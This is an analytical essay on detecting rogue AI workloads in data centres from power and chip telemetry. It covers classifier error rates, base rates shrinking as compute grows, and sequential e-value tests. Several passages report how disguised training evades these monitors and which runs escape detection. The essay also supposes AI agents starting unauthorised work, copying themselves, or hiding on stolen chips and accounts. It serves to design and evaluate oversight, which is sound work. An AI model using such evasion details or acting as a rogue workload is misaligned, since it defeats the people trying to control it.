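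Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern. They tested their classifier on each of four disguises after leaving that disguise out of the training data. It caught at least 99% of traces for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. The extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98% but also added false alarms. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The tracker still caught at least 95% of disguised windows at the building's meter in 43 of the 46 settings that Kimpson and colleagues tried. The strongest disguise hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips, but a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Monitoring for a whole day still catches most of these runs. Nobody has measured how much extra computation the disguise would require for a large model.

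These costs would deter a company that pays for its own chips. A rogue AI system on stolen hardware doesn't pay for the chips, but a slower run gives investigators more time to find it.

Disguising training weakens the evidence from a missing alarm more than the evidence from an alarm. Against the strongest disguise, the tracker flags 27% of training windows and 1% of innocent ones, so an alarm still multiplies the odds of training by 27. But 73% of the disguised windows pass unflagged, compared with 99% of innocent ones, so the absence of an alarm lowers the odds of training by only about a quarter. Without the disguise, it lowers them about 25-fold.

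Training a classifier to recognise disguised workloads can also increase false alarms. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from another H200 set-up. The classifier trained only on ordinary workloads flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, but it missed one disguised training run completely. The classifier also trained on disguised training runs caught all the disguised runs in that comparison, but it flagged 100% of the prompt-reading windows as training.

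Every chatbot reply begins with reading a prompt, so that second classifier would be useless on the equipment Kimpson tested. It would be unfair to judge the method by this result alone, because Kimpson used a different measuring set-up, a much smaller model and only one recording of prompt reading. Still, the errors fell on one kind of legitimate work, and the result shows that a false-positive rate measured in one laboratory can be a poor guide to the rate in another.

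### Innocent work that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested their approach on purpose-built look-alikes. They first built three classifiers that separated simulated training from simulated inference without a single error, and set each to a false-positive rate of 1%. They then simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar cycle:

- a program that goes through every step of training and then throws away the result
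- a program that works out how the weights should change but never changes them
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light calculation
- a power controller that switches up and down at regular intervals
- an inference service whose requests arrive in a regular rhythm

All three classifiers labeled all five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. The original test, on which the classifiers scored perfectly, did not reveal this because it included no innocent loads with a regular cycle.

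If two workloads produce the same pattern of power readings, any detector that uses only those readings will flag both equally often, however sophisticated its classifier. To tell them apart, the monitor needs a different measurement or information from outside the power trace.

How much this matters depends on how common such loads are, which nobody has measured. Few people have a reason to train a model and discard the result, but the other look-alikes are more plausible in a legitimate data centre. On a real Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the card's own power management produced a regular oscillation whenever the load varied. They also expect a training-like cycle in some permitted inference, such as running a model on a large set of test questions in batches. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with similar interference by keeping a list of known sources and ignoring signals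 that match them. A monitor could do the same for each building, but it would then miss any training run with a listed rhythm.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had said in April that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulations, molecular modelling or financial calculations. Gargiulo and Kulp's results are some evidence against this for a probe on a single chip, since they could usually distinguish training from non-AI programs. But those programs were elementary operations that ran for a few seconds, whereas a climate model combines many such operations in changing patterns.

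### Detecting training is different from detecting a lack of permission

Even a perfect training detector would not be enough to identify rogue workloads, because AI companies train models on their own clusters all day with permission, and a rogue system may never train anything.

Take Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and suppose that 20% of the permitted work on a fleet is training, an invented figure. The classifier then flags 98.9% of the permitted training and 3.06% of everything else, so 22% of all permitted work sets off a false alarm. Suppose also that it flags rogue inference as often as permitted inference. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then:

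| What the rogue system is doing | No permitted training on the fleet | 20% of permitted work is training |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 32 | 4.4 |
| Only running inference | 1 | 0.14 |

In the top row, permitted training removes most of the alarm's value. In the bottom row, the rogue system only runs inference. If the fleet has no permitted training, an alarm there is worthless, because the classifier flags rogue and permitted inference at the same rate. With permitted training on the fleet, an alarm makes it less likely that the flagged job is rogue, since it is probably somebody's legitimate training run. None of the three studies tested a case like the bottom row, although copies of an AI system that are running without training would belong there.

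*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a check that learned only from training runs of Llama language models. It classed training runs of Qwen, another language model family, as similar, and inference and image-classifier training as less similar. BERT, an older and smaller language model, fell near the boundary. A monitor might use this check to tell whether a chip is training a language model specifically, but permitted and forbidden language model training runs would still look alike.

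Kimpson's check comes closest to testing whether a workload is permitted, because an alarm means the workload is undeclared, whether or not it is training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct, though they would count as false alarms for a training detector.

The recordings of declared work have to cover everything the operator is allowed to run. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the check flagged every window of it. When the recordings came from one short session, the check flagged 29% of the same text-generation work on other days. Kimpson's declared work came from a single model with 168 million parameters, and a company serving many models to changing numbers of users would have far more to record.

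All the prohibited AI work in Kimpson's test was training, so the test doesn't show how well the check would detect rogue inference. The check's design suggests that it would often miss it. Once text generation is declared, the check accepts it at any hour, even on a chip that its owner believes is idle. A rogue copy of the permitted model, answering similar requests on the same chip, should draw current in the same way as the permitted copy. To tell them apart, the monitor would need to know who started the job and whether they were allowed to, which the power trace doesn't record.

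## Which share shrinks as legitimate AI compute grows

The error rates in those studies describe today's detectors on today's programs. Meanwhile, the legitimate work that a monitor has to search keeps growing, and it seems to follow that finding rogue workloads will keep getting harder. That reasoning has four premises:

1. Legitimate compute keeps growing.
2. Rogue workloads grow more slowly.
3. The number of verdicts grows in step with compute.
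4. The detector's error rate per verdict stays the same.

If all four are true, each true find comes with more and more false alarms. The reason is a simple ratio:

false alarms per true find = (innocent cases × false-positive rate) / (rogue cases × sensitivity)

Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is initially rogue and that the detector catches every rogue case. Suppose also that the total number of cases grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of rogue cases stays the same.

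| Years from now | Base rate | False-positive rate at which half of alarms are correct | False alarms per true find, if the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 in a million | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 25,000 | 40 in a million | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 62,500 | 16 in a million | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 156,000 | 6 in a million | 16 |

The share of this detector's alarms that are correct falls from half at the start to 6% three years later, although the detector hasn't changed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which has a false-positive rate of about 3%, would go from roughly 310 false alarms per correct alarm to 4,800.

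### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, which is now common in AI work, by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *AI Chip Sales* therefore counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

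By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times the total a year earlier. New chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

This total differs from the amount sold each quarter. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales, also measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was sold during the year. Another 2.5-fold rise in sales would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the year before. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total gradually comes to grow at the same rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, so 2.5-fold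 is a fair assumption for the table above.

AI compute may not keep growing this quickly for three years. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep rising quickly. If sales levelled off at 33 million H100-equivalents a year after 2026, total AI compute would grow only 2.9-fold over the next three years. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 would then fall to 1 in 29,000 instead of 1 in 156,000.

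A rogue workload's share of the fleet being monitored also matters more for detection than its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A rogue workload of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have taken up about 10% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6% at the end of 2025. For a company looking for rogue workloads on its own chips, the share could shrink considerably faster than the world average.

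### Whether rogue workloads keep up

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is an assumption, since nobody has a large rogue workload to measure. A workload that size would be about a thirtieth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 10,000 would probably be too few for even one at the usual pace, but they would be plenty for running many copies of a trained model.

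Such a workload would be 1 in 2,000 of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 1,600 of the compute running then. How that share changes depends on how the rogue workload changes. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 312 million H100-equivalents after three years.

| How the rogue workload changes | Its size after three years, in H100-equivalents | Its share of the world's total |
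|---|---|---|
| It stays the same size | 10,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| It grows as fast as the fleet | 156,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| It needs a third as much hardware each year | 370 | 1 in 840,000 |

A fixed size is plausible if a rogue system is limited by money, stolen passwords or the need to stay hidden. Scarce chips also make it harder to grow, because the system must either bid against other renters or steal chips that someone else probably wants to use. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

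There is also good reason to expect rogue workloads to grow as fast as the fleet. Many of the worrying incidents so far began with an AI agent that was running with permission. If every permitted agent has the same small chance of starting unauthorised work, the number of rogue workloads rises with the number of agents, which may be growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the kind of computation that agents need, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. If the number of agents also grew 4.6-fold a year and the risk from each stayed the same, rogue workloads would become about 1.8 times as common per unit of compute each year.

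Use can grow at a different rate from capacity. In one place where Epoch AI could estimate use, it was growing faster: the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers ordered was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. The risk per agent could also change. Better safeguards would lower it, while more capable agents might succeed more often when they try something forbidden. A rogue system that could copy itself onto new machines might also grow faster than the fleet, at least for a while. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the fleet doubles about every nine months, so any rogue population that doubled faster would become less rare.

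The last row of the table has the opposite effect. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a rogue system of a given ability may need less hardware each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how fast prices have fallen. In one, the price of a fixed level of performance may have been falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set. The table uses a rate near the bottom of that range because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder, which doesn't reduce the number of H100-equivalents a system needs.

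A rogue system might not need a data centre at all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A data-centre monitor would never check a copy running on a gaming computer, so a better detector would not help find it.

More efficient AI lowers the smallest size at which a rogue workload is worth worrying about, but it doesn't necessarily make actual rogue workloads smaller. A system that already had 10,000 H100-equivalents could use the efficiency gains to run more copies on the same chips.

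The premise that rogue workloads grow more slowly than legitimate compute is therefore shaky. Even if it is false, the number of false alarms rises with the number of innocent cases. If rogue workloads grow as fast as the fleet, precision stays the same, but the number of alarms investigators face grows 2.5-fold each year.

### Chips, jobs, customers and facilities

The shares in the last table are shares of compute, but a base rate is a share of cases. The two move together only if the number of cases grows with compute, which depends on the unit of decision.

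In a hypothetical fleet, a million chips in 50 facilities run 20,000 jobs for 1,000 customers. One job is rogue and uses 1,000 chips. The fleet then doubles to two million chips, while the rogue job stays the same size. The new chips could all be used to enlarge the existing legitimate jobs, to run extra jobs for the same customers at the same sites, or to serve new customers at new sites.

| Unit of decision | Base rate today | Existing jobs double in size | Same customers run twice as many jobs | Twice as many jobs, customers and sites |
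|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Job | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Customer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Facility | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |

The number of verdicts grows almost in proportion to compute if the monitor classifies chips, but the relationship can be far from proportional if it classifies other units, such as jobs. When a job doubles in size, a monitor that classifies jobs still produces one verdict for it, while a monitor that classifies chips produces many more.

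Even for chips it is only approximately true, because each new generation does more work per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped about 65% more TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled. The difference is smaller in years without a big change of generation. The sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google shipments rose 2.5-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, from about 660,000 chips to 1.62 million, and the computing power of those chips rose 2.6-fold.

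Large training jobs have grown mostly in size rather than number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the computation in the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year, while the number of notable models with known training computation had grown by only 18% a year since 2010. At that pace, a monitor that gave one verdict per notable model would give about 1.6 times as many verdicts after three years. This leaves out the many smaller runs behind each model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Agents may be different because a single request can set off many short tasks. If each task counts as a job, the number of jobs could easily grow faster than compute.

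Customers and owners are much more concentrated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably a little under half of the compute running worldwide. A monitor that judged whole customers would need only five judgments to cover all of that, and OpenAI's fourfold growth that year wouldn't have increased the number. Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

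AI compute can also grow within existing facilities. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. Anyone monitoring the site's power use would have had one facility to judge on both dates.

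If monitors judge whole facilities or companies, the base rate per facility stays the same as legitimate compute grows, but sensitivity probably falls because a rogue workload of a given size becomes a smaller share of the total. A rogue workload of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been 10% of Colossus 1 in September 2024 and 5% in February 2025. Kimpson and colleagues tested their power-meter tracker on facilities where one training run made up most of the load, so their test provides no evidence that the tracker would catch a run that made up 5%. A facility-level alarm is also less useful, because investigators would still have to search 200,000 H100-equivalents.

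Monitoring single chips rather than larger units shows each chip's activity clearly, but it creates millions of chances for error. A job spread over 1,000 chips can also set off 1,000 separate alarms, all for the same job.

The most sensible unit is probably about as large as the workload the monitor is trying to find, usually a job or a customer's account. Permission also attaches to jobs and accounts, so an investigator can check whether anyone approved them. This choice works badly if the rogue system hides inside a larger permitted job, where it is again a small part of a big case. If it spreads across hundreds of stolen accounts instead, each counts as a rogue case, so the base rate per account rises and catching one may expose the rest.

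### Whether the error rate stays the same

The false-positive rate would have to fall by 60% a year to offset 2.5-fold annual growth in innocent cases. That is a steep decline, but a larger fleet also supplies more examples of legitimate work for detectors to learn from.

By the rule of three, the monitor needs about 30,000 independent innocent cases without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate of 100 in a million. To support 6.4 in a million, the figure for even odds after three years, it needs about 470,000. That is 15.6 times as many, exactly the factor by which the fleet has grown. A monitor that tests its detector on a constant share of the fleet could therefore, in principle, keep verifying the rate it needs, if the detector can achieve that rate.

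More data improves a detector when its mistakes come from missing examples. For example, anyone who left prompt reading out of the recordings for Kimpson's check would quickly notice the false alarms and add it. If growth mostly means more customers running the same popular programs, each correction prevents more future false alarms, and the error rate should fall. Extra examples don't help when innocent work produces the same readings as the target.

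New kinds of legitimate work can also make a detector worse. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 familiar jobs but 5% of jobs of a kind it hasn't seen. If unfamiliar work is 1% of all jobs, the overall false-positive rate is about 6 in 10,000, and that 1% causes five-sixths of the false alarms. The overall rate then depends mainly on what sort of growth the fleet has:

| Share of jobs that are unfamiliar | Overall false-positive rate |
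|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 26 in 10,000 |

The top row shows what would happen if the fleet grew 2.5-fold and all the added jobs were familiar. A wave of new agent products could produce something more like the bottom row. New software seems to matter more here than new hardware, judging by Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

The 2026 detector studies each give error rates for a single point in time, so they can't show which of these effects is stronger. A constant error rate is a reasonable middle assumption, but it is probably wrong for any particular fleet. The rate is likely to fall for months as the monitor learns the usual programs, then jump when customers start doing something new.

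### When a large training run stops being unusual

Size is one signal that becomes less useful as legitimate AI compute grows. Regulators have used the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), to pick out models that deserve extra attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing a possible "systemic risk".

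When few developers could train models above 10^25 FLOP, a run of that size was remarkable in itself. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold and another 22 that might be, in a list that ends at about the middle of 2025. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

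The same thing is happening one step higher. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. A few months later Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would pass that mark, under three sets of assumptions about investment and competition:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
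| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These figures undercount lawful training because they include only announced, notable models and count all versions built on one training run as a single model. The undercount is worst far below the frontier. At 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models, but only 156 met its standard for notable ones.

A simple detector might raise an alarm for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Its false-positive rate is the share of lawful runs above that threshold, which was close to zero in early 2025. Assuming a constant error rate is too optimistic for this detector, because the rate rises each year as ordinary developers reach that scale, even though the rule and the measurements stay the same.

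A regulator could raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. In the median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run, so runs near the top would still be rare enough to examine one by one. But the detector would ignore everything below the new threshold, and the computation needed for a given ability is falling so quickly that a run that is modest for 2030 could produce a model more capable than the largest of 2025.

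## How many false alarms to expect, and how longer observation reduces them

A monitor can estimate its false alarms in advance with one multiplication:

expected false alarms = innocent cases checked × false-positive rate

A continuous monitor checks the same facility repeatedly, and each check of an innocent facility counts as another innocent case, so the number of cases is easy to underestimate. A meter that gives a verdict every five minutes gives 288 a day. At the 1% false-positive rate that Kimpson and colleagues set for their power-meter tracker, such a meter would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day at an innocent facility.

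| What the monitor checks every five minutes | Verdicts a day | False alarms a day at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One facility | 288 | 2.9 |
| 335 to 1,325 facilities | 96,000 to 382,000 | 960 to 3,800 |
| 10,000 facilities | 2.9 million | 28,800 |
| 100,000 chips, judged separately | 28.8 million | 288,000 |

These facility counts are realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. Both ranges probably leave out some sites. The 1% rate in the bottom row is borrowed for illustration, since the tracker measures a whole building's power.

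### An estimate from published job counts

If a monitor classifies each job separately, the number of false alarms to expect depends on how many jobs a cluster runs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta with about 24,000 chips between them. Users submitted around 7,200 jobs a day to one and 4,400 to the other. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A detector that wrongly flagged the same share of jobs would raise about 355 false alarms a day across both clusters.

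Other clusters would produce a similar number of false alarms or fewer. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, or about 8,500 a day, which would mean about 260 false alarms a day. On the university cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs in ten days, which would mean about 23 false alarms a day. Judging each user once over the whole ten days, instead of judging each job, would produce about five false alarms in total.

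Meta's clusters ran roughly one job a day for every two chips. If the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 had carried jobs at that rate, the same detector would have raised about 200,000 false alarms a day. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because research clusters run many small jobs, while a chatbot service can occupy the same chips for weeks. Rahman and Tajdari also measured their false-alarm rate on 30-second windows, so applying it to whole jobs is an approximation. All these estimates ignore permitted training, which the actual classifier would also flag, including about 8,400 of ByteDance's 8,500 daily jobs.

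### Why repeated checks multiply false alarms

If windows are independent, an innocent facility with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each window has an 11% chance of at least one in an hour and a 94% chance in a day, and is practically certain to have one within a week. Meta let a job run for up to seven days, which is 20,160 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per window, an innocent job of that length would be falsely flagged more than 600 times.

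Scientists make this mistake when they test their data repeatedly and stop as soon as the result looks significant. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that under most ordinary tests, anyone who keeps checking will eventually find an effect that isn't there. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the problem in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. A test with a 5% false-positive rate was applied after every ten respondents, 241 times in all, and it found a false effect at some point in about 35% of the surveys. Each check reused all the earlier answers, which kept the figure well below 100%. Each window of a power meter's readings contains new data, so false alarms accumulate faster.

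A much stricter threshold for each window would reduce false alarms, but it would be hard to validate and would miss many disguised runs, whose windows often look only slightly suspicious. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per facility per day, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 3.5 in a million per window. By the rule of three, evidence for that rate would require about 860,000 innocent windows without a false alarm, or more than eight years of readings from one meter.

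Strict checks can work when the target is easy to recognise. Meta's clusters check every server every five minutes for faults such as an unresponsive chip. The larger cluster has about 2,000 servers, so a 1% error rate per check would produce more than 5,000 false alarms a day. Meta's engineers tuned the checks until fewer than 1% of successfully completed jobs had a failed check. Many jobs last for hours and go through many checks, so the error rate per check must be far lower than 1%. But a broken chip gives a clearer signal than a disguised training run, and an engineer who investigates a failed check can find out what was wrong.

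### Counting suspicious windows

The better remedy is to wait and judge the windows together. An innocent facility with a 1% false-positive rate will have about 3 flagged windows a day. A training run would average about 78, even under the strongest disguise Kimpson and colleagues tested, which hides 73% of windows.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only when a facility reaches ten flagged windows in a day. If innocent windows are independent, an innocent facility reaches ten on about 0.08% of days. The 10,000 facilities in the table would then produce about 8 false alarms a day instead of 28,800, with the same meters and tracker. Extra observation multiplied false alarms when every flag raised one, but it reduces them under this rule because chance rarely produces ten flags at one facility in a day.

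Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule of this kind, and it raised 2 false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. But the monitor has to fix the observation time in advance. An investigator who stops at noon because the count looks suggestive has gone back to repeated checking. The rule also discards information, because a window that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one that far exceeds it.

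### A test that allows continuous checking

Kimpson and colleagues' main test avoids both problems. For each five-minute window, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the tracker's score, which measures how strongly a training-like cycle shows up in the power readings.
2. It compares that score with the scores of 5,000 windows known to be innocent. The share that score at least as high is the p-value, written *p*. To avoid a value of zero, the monitor adds 1 to the count and divides by 5,001.
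3. It converts the p-value into an e-value, *e* = 1 / (2√*p*).
4. It multiplies the e-value into a running product that starts at 1.
5. It raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the monitor is willing to accept over the whole test. Kimpson and colleagues chose α = 0.1%, so the product has to pass 1,000.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as the payout on a $1 bet against the facility's innocence. If the facility is innocent, the bet makes no profit on average. Multiplying the e-values from successive windows is equivalent to betting the whole payout from each window on the next. If $1 grows to $1,000 this way, either the bettor was very lucky or the facility is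 not innocent.

| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 1 in 5,001 (the lowest possible) | 35 |

According to *E-values* (2019), any formula can convert p-values to e-values if smaller p-values never give smaller e-values and the e-values average at most 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1. One such formula is 1 / (2√*p*), which averages exactly 1.

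For example, five windows with invented p-values of 1%, 30%, 0.2%, 4% and 0.1% have e-values of 5, 0.91, 11.2, 2.5 and 15.8. The running product starts at 5, falls to 4.6, then rises to 51, 128 and about 2,000, so the alarm sounds after 25 minutes. The second window's p-value of 30% reduced the product only a little. No single window can trigger the alarm, because the highest possible e-value is about 35. Two windows with that e-value give a product of about 1,250, which is enough, so the fastest possible alarm takes ten minutes.

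The guarantee against false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains in terms of betting. If you make a series of fair bets and can't go into debt, your chance of ever doubling your money is at most 50%, and your chance of ever multiplying it by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

To see why, imagine 1,000 gamblers who start with $1 each, make only fair bets, and walk away if they ever reach $1,000. Fair bets don't change their expected total wealth, which stays at $1,000. Nobody can have less than zero, so on average at most one of them can reach $1,000. This is true however many bets they make. A monitor can therefore check the product after every window, indefinitely, without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

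A test that can stop at any time also finishes sooner in clear cases. Ramdas and Wang give the example of testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while a test that multiplies up the evidence after each toss needs about 140 on average.

### What the test caught in a day

Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated innocent facilities for 24 hours each. It raised 3 false alarms (0.15%), where the theory allows about 2. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate is fairly wide, from 0.05% to 0.44%.

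They then ran it on the two kinds of disguised training that the tracker found hardest, with 200 day-long runs of each:

| Time watched | Easier disguise: runs caught | Harder disguise: runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | not needed | 87% |

Watching for longer than a day would hardly improve the 87%. For 25 of the 200 runs under the harder disguise, the evidence does not grow on average, so this test is unlikely to catch them later either. Under the conversion formula, the product grows over many windows only if the geometric mean of the p-values (the average suited to multiplication) is below 25%. For an innocent facility, that mean is about 37%. A run whose mean falls between those figures looks slightly suspicious all day, but its product keeps shrinking.

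A more cautious bet, *e* = 0.8 / *p*^0.2, could catch some of these runs. It also averages 1 for innocent windows, and its product grows whenever the geometric mean of the p-values is below about 33%. It is slower, though, because even the lowest possible p-value multiplies the product by only 4.4 instead of 35.

Pooling also makes an alarm better evidence. Against the harder disguise, an alarm from a single window multiplies the odds of hidden training by 27. An alarm from the day-long test multiplies them by 870 at the intended false-alarm rate, or about 580 at the measured one. If 1 facility in 10,000 is hiding such a run, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.3% to between 5% and 8%. A day without an alarm is also better evidence than a single window without one, and lowers the odds nearly eightfold.

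Across 10,000 facilities, running one test per facility at α = 0.1% produces about 10 false alarms in total, however long the tests run, while the single-window detector produces 28,800 every day.

Because the evidence from successive windows is multiplied together, a monitor can make false alarms much rarer with little extra delay. If the product for a hidden run grows by half with each window, raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 makes false alarms ten times rarer and delays detection by about half an hour. If the number of innocent facilities grew 2.5-fold a year, the monitor could keep the total number of false alarms steady by raising the threshold 2.5-fold each year, which would add 10 to 15 minutes to detection each time. Legitimate growth is therefore a much smaller problem for a monitor that can wait than for one that must decide every five minutes, provided that innocent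 windows behave as the theory assumes.

### Restarting the test spends a new allowance

The total of 10 false alarms applies to one test per facility. In practice a monitor can't run a single test forever, because the test becomes less and less sensitive to anything new. While a facility is innocent, the test's product typically falls to about a tenth of its value every hour, so after a day it is around 10^−24.

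Evidence from a hidden run that began the next morning would have to make up all of that before triggering an alarm. If that evidence grew by half with each window, the alarm would take about 13 hours instead of an hour and a half. Kimpson and colleagues' runs were training from the first minute, so their detection times don't include this delay.

The monitor can restart the product at 1 every day, but each restart adds another 0.1% chance of a false alarm. For 10,000 facilities, that means about 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. This is still nearly 3,000 times fewer than the single-window detector would raise, but the total now grows with time. False alarms also accumulate if the monitor starts a new test for every job. On Meta's two clusters, with 11,600 jobs a day, it would raise up to 12 false alarms a day.

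Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, contrasts a one-off test, which has a fixed allowance for false alarms over all time, with a monitor that waits indefinitely for something to change. The monitor's allowance usually grows with each reading, and it may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Engineers often judge these monitors by the average time until the first false alarm, but Ramdas points out that this average can hide many early mistakes. If half of all innocent facilities set off an alarm on the first day and the other half after 2,000 days, the average is still about 1,000 days.

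An e-detector, the method that Ramdas analyses, rules this out. In one common version, the monitor starts a new $1 bet at every window, keeps all the earlier bets running and adds up their value. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 288,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1% in the first day and 1% in the first ten days. A daily restart allows about the same chance of false alarms, but with an e-detector the monitor keeps the evidence from a late-evening run past midnight. However, the threshold is 288 times as high, so detection takes about 70 minutes longer for a run whose evidence grows by half with each window.

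### Innocent work that keeps looking suspicious

All of these guarantees assume that whether an innocent window looks suspicious is a matter of chance, independent of the windows before it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated facilities that fit this assumption fairly well, but they warn that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated, for example because the same background work runs for weeks.

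An innocent facility that resembles training slightly but steadily can set off a false alarm in the pooled test. For example, unusual cooling equipment or an unusual mix of customers might give all of a facility's windows a p-value of about 10%. A detector that flags windows at the 1% level would never raise an alarm there, but in the pooled test each window multiplies the product by 1.6, and the alarm sounds after 80 minutes. The more cautious bet that would catch weakly suspicious training runs would also flag this facility, but more slowly.

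Rahman and Tajdari's results are weak evidence that errors do persist in this way. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate on 5-second windows and 98.21% accurate on 30-second windows. If its mistakes came from random noise, six times as much data should have removed many of them. The near-identical figures suggest that some programs resemble the wrong class for as long as they run, although the classifier reads chip counters and the tracker might behave differently.

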